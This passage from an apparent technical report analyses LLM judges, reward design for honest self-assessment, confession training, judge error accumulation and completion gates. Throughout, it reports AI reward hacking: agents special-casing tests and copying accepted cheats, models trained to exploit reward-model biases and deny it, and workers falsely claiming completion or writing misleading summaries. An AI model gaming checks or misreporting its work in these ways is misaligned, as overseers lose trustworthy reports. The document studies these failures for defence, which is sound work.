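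The loops above reward a model for approving of its work or agreeing with itself, but a developer can instead reward it for assessing its work accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical proofs, which may have no final number to compare with an answer key. When the researchers asked an earlier model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws.

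Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team trained a judge to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the judge followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'.

A judge could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the judge's critiques, and the team trained a second judge to check whether the named faults existed and justified the score. Multiplying the first judge's reward by the second judge's score raised the average quality of the first judge's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The second judge also measured that improvement, so the figures may overstate the gain.

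**The prover.** The worker writes a proof followed by an assessment of it in the judge's format. If it follows the format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × critique quality

The proof score comes from the judge, and the critique quality is a grade for how well the worker describes the faults in its own proof. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the judge gives it 0, a worker that claims a perfect 1 gets nothing for either the proof or the assessment, while one that scores itself 0 and describes the flaw accurately gets 0.24.

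| Judge's score for the proof | Worker claims a perfect proof | Worker describes the flaw accurately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | At most 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | – |

A correct proof still gets a much higher reward than an honest assessment of a flawed one, so the model has an incentive to fix the errors it finds.

But the incentive depends on how often the judge misses the fatal flaw. If the judge misses it and gives the proof 1, a worker that hides the flaw can earn 1.00, while one that scores itself 0 earns 0.76. Suppose the judge misses such flaws with probability q, and the critique gets full marks whenever the worker's score matches the judge's. Hiding the flaw then earns q on average, and admitting it earns 0.24 + 0.52q. Admitting the flaw is better for the worker only if q is below 0.5. Changing the weights of 0.76 and 0.24 would change the size of the advantage but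 not this threshold.

As the worker improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the judge needs new training data for the next round. The system generates many critiques of each new proof and uses the second judge to check the reported faults. If the second judge confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof receives their score, and if it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof receives 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

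The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs. These results took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. The team didn't publish a comparison with a worker trained without the self-assessment reward, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed to the results.

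### Confessions and a separate reviewer

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method in which a model follows its main answer with a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by writing special cases for them. If admitting this lowered the task reward, training would favour hiding it. If the confession is rewarded separately, the agent loses nothing by admitting it. But the agent also keeps the reward for cheating, so confessions can expose the behaviour without making it less common. The grader must also be able to recognise the cheating, or a confession that leaves it out could earn full marks.

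*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) says that confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the false confessions to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. For example, a model that miscounts its words may wrongly report that it kept to a word limit. Rewarding honesty can't fix this mistake unless the model also learns to check its count.

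Dietz and colleagues point out that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its main task, so it could affect performance. They instead trained a reviewer in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. Once the answer is complete, the system switches them on and prompts the model for a review. The reviewer can use the model's internal state as well as its text, and training the reviewer can't change the answers.

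They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. Half of the test responses showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Affected responses detected | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The model with the trained reviewer | 96.6% | 4.7% |

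The ordinary Llama had neither the review training nor any knowledge of the biases, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But in some reports, the trained reviewer named a specific invented bias, such as a preference for giving countries' populations in brackets. The review training had included no examples of these biases, so the reviewer must have drawn on what the model had learned earlier. The team trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts. Ordinary reward hacking may also leave a less distinct trace than a bias deliberately trained into a model.

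### What still has to come from outside

All of these designs use information that the model didn't produce. Yuan and colleagues started from human rankings, and Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians to score both proofs and critiques. Majority voting works without labels for a while, but the developer needs some true answers to know when to stop. The extra reviewer learned from critiques by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw how the model responded both with and without a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, a comparison that an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have had.

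He and colleagues argue for rewards from compilers, proof checkers and simulators, because these don't become less reliable as the model improves. Their preliminary experiments with such checks showed steady improvement without the collapse. However, these tools can check only part of the work in a four-hour software build.

### From proofs to long agent work

Majority voting transfers poorly to long agent work because good results may not match the way correct answers to a math problem do. Two good music programs may have no files in common, so there is no majority answer to reward.

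Rewarding accurate self-assessment is more promising, because a worker's final report could replace the prover's assessment. But a proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it, whereas judging a program requires evidence from its files, its behaviour and the record of the run. Training is also more expensive. If each attempt cost $124, as the music program did, a group of 16 attempts at one task would cost about $2,000.

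A judge that often misses faults could also reward a worker for hiding them. On Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the judge that checked every step missed 41 of 50 invented promises in replies. If a judge in training missed faults at that rate, the DeepSeekMath-V2 formula would give a worker an average reward of 0.82 for hiding a fault and 0.67 for admitting it. A developer would need to measure the miss rate for each kind of fault, because a judge with a low overall miss rate could still reward hiding some kinds.

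*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models judge their own attempts after different kinds of training. As the models got better at producing final answers, they also got better at judging them, but they sometimes got worse at judging the full reasoning. The model trained on tasks with many tool calls judged the full reasoning best, which is encouraging for agents that check their own runs.

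The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that practises judging its own attempts when its training stalls. Its developers gave more weight to difficult cases and tied the effect of this practice to the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts. They report faster learning and better results.

*VeriHarness* (2026) comes closest to long agent work. The worker's own model compares several attempts at a task and tests the claims they disagree on against evidence from the working environment. It also challenges the claims they all agree on, since every attempt may contain the same mistake. Revising the work with this evidence raised average scores across five benchmarks by more than six points over a single attempt, for each of two models. This shows that a model can usefully check its own long work when it has to consult the environment. The experiment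 didn't use the verdicts as a training reward, so it doesn't show whether they would stay accurate if the worker's reward depended on them.

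## How errors build up when a judge is used again and again in one run

A judge's errors can also do harm when no model is being trained. A long run may call on the judge many times, so a small error rate per verdict can become a large one for the whole run. Anthropic's video-game maker went through ten graded stages, and *Define outcomes* allows up to 20 rounds of revision.

### Two calculations

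Suppose a worker keeps resubmitting faulty work without fixing it, and the judge's false positive rate is f. The judge rejects each submission with probability 1 − f. If its verdicts are independent, it rejects all k submissions with probability (1 − f)^k, so:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.05 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. One pass is enough, because the run stops there.

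| False positive rate | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions | 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

False negatives build up across stages. If a run has ten sound stages and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, the probability that all ten pass on the first try is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In the other 40% of runs, the judge sends back at least one stage that needed no changes.

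### Shared errors and real repairs

Both results assume that each verdict is independent, even when the judge sees the same work again. But a false positive rate of 5% could also mean that the judge always accepts the same 5% of faulty work, in which case resubmitting it unchanged makes no difference. The next table uses the same simple model as the panel calculation: the judge repeats its first verdict on some share of the work and decides independently on the rest. Both error rates are 5%, and errors on different stages are independent.

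| Share of work on which the verdict never changes | Faulty work passes within 10 submissions | Ten sound stages all pass within two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 61% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% |

A consistent judge rarely passes faulty work by luck, but it also keeps rejecting the sound work it has misjudged. Yang and colleagues measured correlations between repeated verdicts of about 0.7 for one family of models and 0.95 for another, which correspond to the third and fourth rows. Workers usually change something between submissions, so verdicts in a real run are probably less correlated. A judge can also make the same error at different stages. If it misreads the specification the same way throughout, more than 60% of sound runs pass at the first try, but the failures come in clusters.

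Real repairs lower the chance that the run ends with faulty work accepted. Suppose the worker fixes the fault after a rejection with probability g, and the judge passes all repaired work. Over ten rounds, that chance falls from 40% to 19% if g is 0.2, and to 10% if g is 0.5. Revisions that only hide the fault raise the chance. If the false positive rate starts at 5% and climbs by five points each round, the judge passes the faulty work within ten rounds 97% of the time. When the judge rejects a stage that was already sound, revising it can't help and may introduce a fault.

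Some systems start again after a rejection instead of revising. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that the accepted attempt is correct after N fresh attempts:

chance of a correct result = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the share of attempts that are both correct and accepted, and s is the share accepted. The judge's precision is a / s, and the chance of a correct result cannot exceed it, however many attempts the agent makes. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the first of the two web judges used earlier to explain error rates gives a 20% chance of a correct result after one attempt and 56% after ten, with a limit of 57%. The second gives 88% after ten attempts, with a limit of 97%.

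The formula in this form treats every task as equally hard. In data that Iyengar analysed, a small Llama model solved the average math problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that programming tasks also vary in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the hard ones that remain.

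Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve this. A third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers precision whenever it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on the math problems but not on a set of science questions.

Errors can also accumulate in the results a system keeps. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated discovery, shows that if the false positive rate stays fixed while real discoveries become rarer, invalid results can enter the collection faster than new valid ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 candidates are valid, a judge with a 5% false positive rate admits about 49 invalid results and at most 20 valid ones.

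### Revisions that please the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed in an early experiment that a judge's score can diverge from the quality of the work within one conversation. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each of 23 college application essays and suggested improvements, and another copy revised it. Three people also rated every version without seeing the other versions of the same essay.

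With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than the raters did, and in the last round the human ratings fell while the judge's score held steady. The judge and the raters agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings of its later essays rose.

The same GPT-3.5 judge stayed close to the human ratings when it saw one essay at a time without the earlier rounds, so the history mattered as well as the model. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge each saw. The gap appeared when both saw the same number, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The team suspects that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the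 rubric in the same way, but it didn't test different models as writer and judge. These models are now old, and essay quality is more subjective than whether a program works.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while specific requests kept producing the intended changes. In an example from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model revised its answers repeatedly with no judge, and the answers grew wordier. The ninth revision beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge compared each revision with the previous version and stopped the process when there was no improvement, the first revision beat the original 94% of the time and the fourth beat it every time. The last figure covers only the smaller group of answers that passed the earlier rounds. The example suggests that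 a judge does less harm when it can keep the old version than when the loop always moves on to the new one.

In Anthropic's web-design runs, a worker revised each page 5 to 15 times in response to a judge's scores and critique. The scores rose and then levelled off. Anthropic's engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, and the designs tended to become more complicated over the rounds. But in at least one case, a site for a Dutch art museum, stopping early would have missed a more original design. The worker had a polished but predictable page by round nine, then discarded it in round ten and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The engineer had not seen a leap like that from a single attempt.

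A loop with a fixed number of rounds returns whatever it produced last. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, with a hard limit as a backup. That rule still depends on a quality score. A developer can reduce the risk by saving every version and having a person, or a judge that hasn't seen the history, compare them at the end.

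### When the judge itself drifts

A judge's scores can rise or fall during a run even when the work hasn't changed. Its standard can shift because of what is in its context, or because somebody changes its instructions or the model behind it.

**Earlier verdicts** have a measured effect on a judge's scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier failing score. The researchers chose that score at random, so it carried no information about the text's quality.

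| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges, though for some the drop was tiny. The pass-rate changes for the two Llama models in the table could be due to chance. The effect was weakest on code review, averaging 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 on the other kinds of text. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

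Showing a judge the old label also made it less likely to correct a mistake. When GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another model had misclassified, it corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Telling the judge to ignore the earlier information helped in a second test on the same kind of messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on a summarisation task. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the information out.

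These results are the opposite of those in the essay experiment, where the history raised scores. The essay judge saw earlier drafts and its own feedback on them, while these judges saw only a failing score. In a staged build, a leftover failing score could make the judge reject a sound stage again, so retries would correct fewer false negatives than they would if each judgment were independent.

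**Earlier write-ups** may have a similar influence. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt reports that agents continuing a project often failed to mention earlier cheating, and he suspects that misleading write-ups had partly convinced them. Nobody has measured how such write-ups change a judge's error rate from one round to the next.

**Shortened histories** are another possible cause. Anthropic found that replacing old messages with a summary wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Starting a fresh agent with a written handover worked better, but used more tokens and made the system more complicated. That finding concerns workers, and extending it to judges is conjecture, but a judge whose summary leaves out why it rejected the last version might pass the same fault later.

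Seemingly minor **changes to a judge's criteria** can shift its scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one example of a four-point answer to a judge's prompt changed its scores for unrelated answers. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a more extreme case. One model was repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions for rating code, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

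Fixed, scored examples can also reduce a judge's drift between rounds. Anthropic's engineer found this with the web-design judge, though the post gives no measurement.

If a provider replaces the model behind a judge partway through a run, scores could change suddenly. When Li and colleagues regraded the same office work with a different judge, the rate of full completion fell from 52% to 30%. A drop of that size during a run would look like a collapse in the worker's performance. A developer can detect a change in the judge by having it regrade the same few pieces of work at intervals.

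### How accepted cheating spreads

When several agents share a project, wrongly passing one agent's work can also change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified.

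In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 7% of those working alone.

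In the first round, when the record was still empty and there were no cheats to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that statement, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it.

Most of the models cheated more often after seeing one accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

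Rejecting the cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, a judge model that read the code replaced the automatic check. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. The 34% is hard to interpret alone, because 6% to 33% of team members cheated with an empty record, depending on their instructions. The experiments that changed only the label are clearer. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. An agent that sees a rejected cheat can still learn a method that passes the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

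Cheating could carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat, and 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater, and nothing was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Without warnings, the overall rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread didn't continue indefinitely.

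The timing of warnings mattered in a smaller team experiment. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. A judge should therefore finish its checks before other agents can see a verdict.

All the problems had a test that honest work couldn't pass, which gave the agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. In most of the experiments, the researcher also planted the first cheat, so those experiments don't show how often such a chain begins in ordinary use.

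### Gates before a run may stop

A completion gate is a condition that a run has to meet before it can end. Gates address different problems, and each has a price:

| Gate | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on retries | Endless rejections, and the growing chance of a lucky pass | Some work stays unfinished, and somebody has to take it over |
| External count | A claim of completion before enough items have passed | A reliable check for every item, and possibly the whole budget |
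| Audit of the final state | Approval when parts are missing or later steps have undone them | Another round of checks, with errors of its own |
| Checklist with a stop condition | Some skipped instructions and early exits | Slower work and a good deal of prompt writing |

**A limit on retries** keeps k small in the first formula. *SciDER* (2026), a system for automated research, allows two retries by default. Wahi's system allows three attempts and then restores the last version that worked. It also runs mechanical checks first, and the judge can't overrule a failed check. Wahi warns that if a model remembers every objection during the retries, it may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

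**An external count** works when the goal is a set number of separate items. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find 10 to 100 files or other items in software projects, or to complete 3 to 20 small data tasks. A program checked each submission and counted the distinct valid ones. In one version, the software did not let the agent stop until the count reached the target.

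The gate ended false claims of completion, but it did little to help agents finish. On the search tasks, its effect on the success rate ranged from −6 to +17 percentage points, depending on the model and software. On the data tasks, no agent succeeded with or without it, and every gated run used up its budget. Many agents repeated work or inspected items without submitting them.

Success rose to 69–78% on the search tasks and 25–50% on the data tasks when the software also kept track of progress, filtered out duplicates and directed the agent to what remained. A written checklist didn't help. Claude Code and Codex each completed seven of nine searches for 50 items but only three of nine searches for 100, with or without one. Tracking progress in software requires a check that runs during the work, so it can't cover qualities that only a person can judge at the end.

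**An audit of the final state** checks the whole product again when the worker reports that it is done. In one *StructAgent* task, an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. When the agent first claimed to be done, the auditor rejected the work because only 8 cells were filled. It accepted the work once all 21 were filled. An agent without the auditor left many cells blank and put a copied search query in another.

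Across 354 runs, the final check accepted 67% of successful runs when the system checked only screenshots, and 81% when it also checked files and application data. But the published scores imply a precision of about 72%, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. Some of the system's remaining failures occurred because a later action undid work that an earlier check had approved. A system that grades each stage only once has the same weakness, so the last check should repeat the important earlier ones.

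Greenblatt developed **a checklist with a stop condition** for Redwood Research's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The worker often ignored instructions to be thorough, so he required it to go through an exit checklist and have a separate reviewer confirm that it had followed its instructions. A program also blocked the worker from stopping until it wrote a set sentence saying it had completed everything. The worker sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

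Greenblatt had to close other loopholes too. The worker would fix a few problems and skip the rest of the list, so he made it start again from the top after each repair. It also used time limits and budgets as excuses to finish early, so he avoided mentioning time and suggests setting budgets very high. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without a checklist, it still skipped parts of the task. His best compromise was a shorter checklist and a review by another model. If anything was missing, he used a new worker with a fresh context. This mostly stopped workers from finishing early, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and the workers' accounts still sometimes misled the reviewers.
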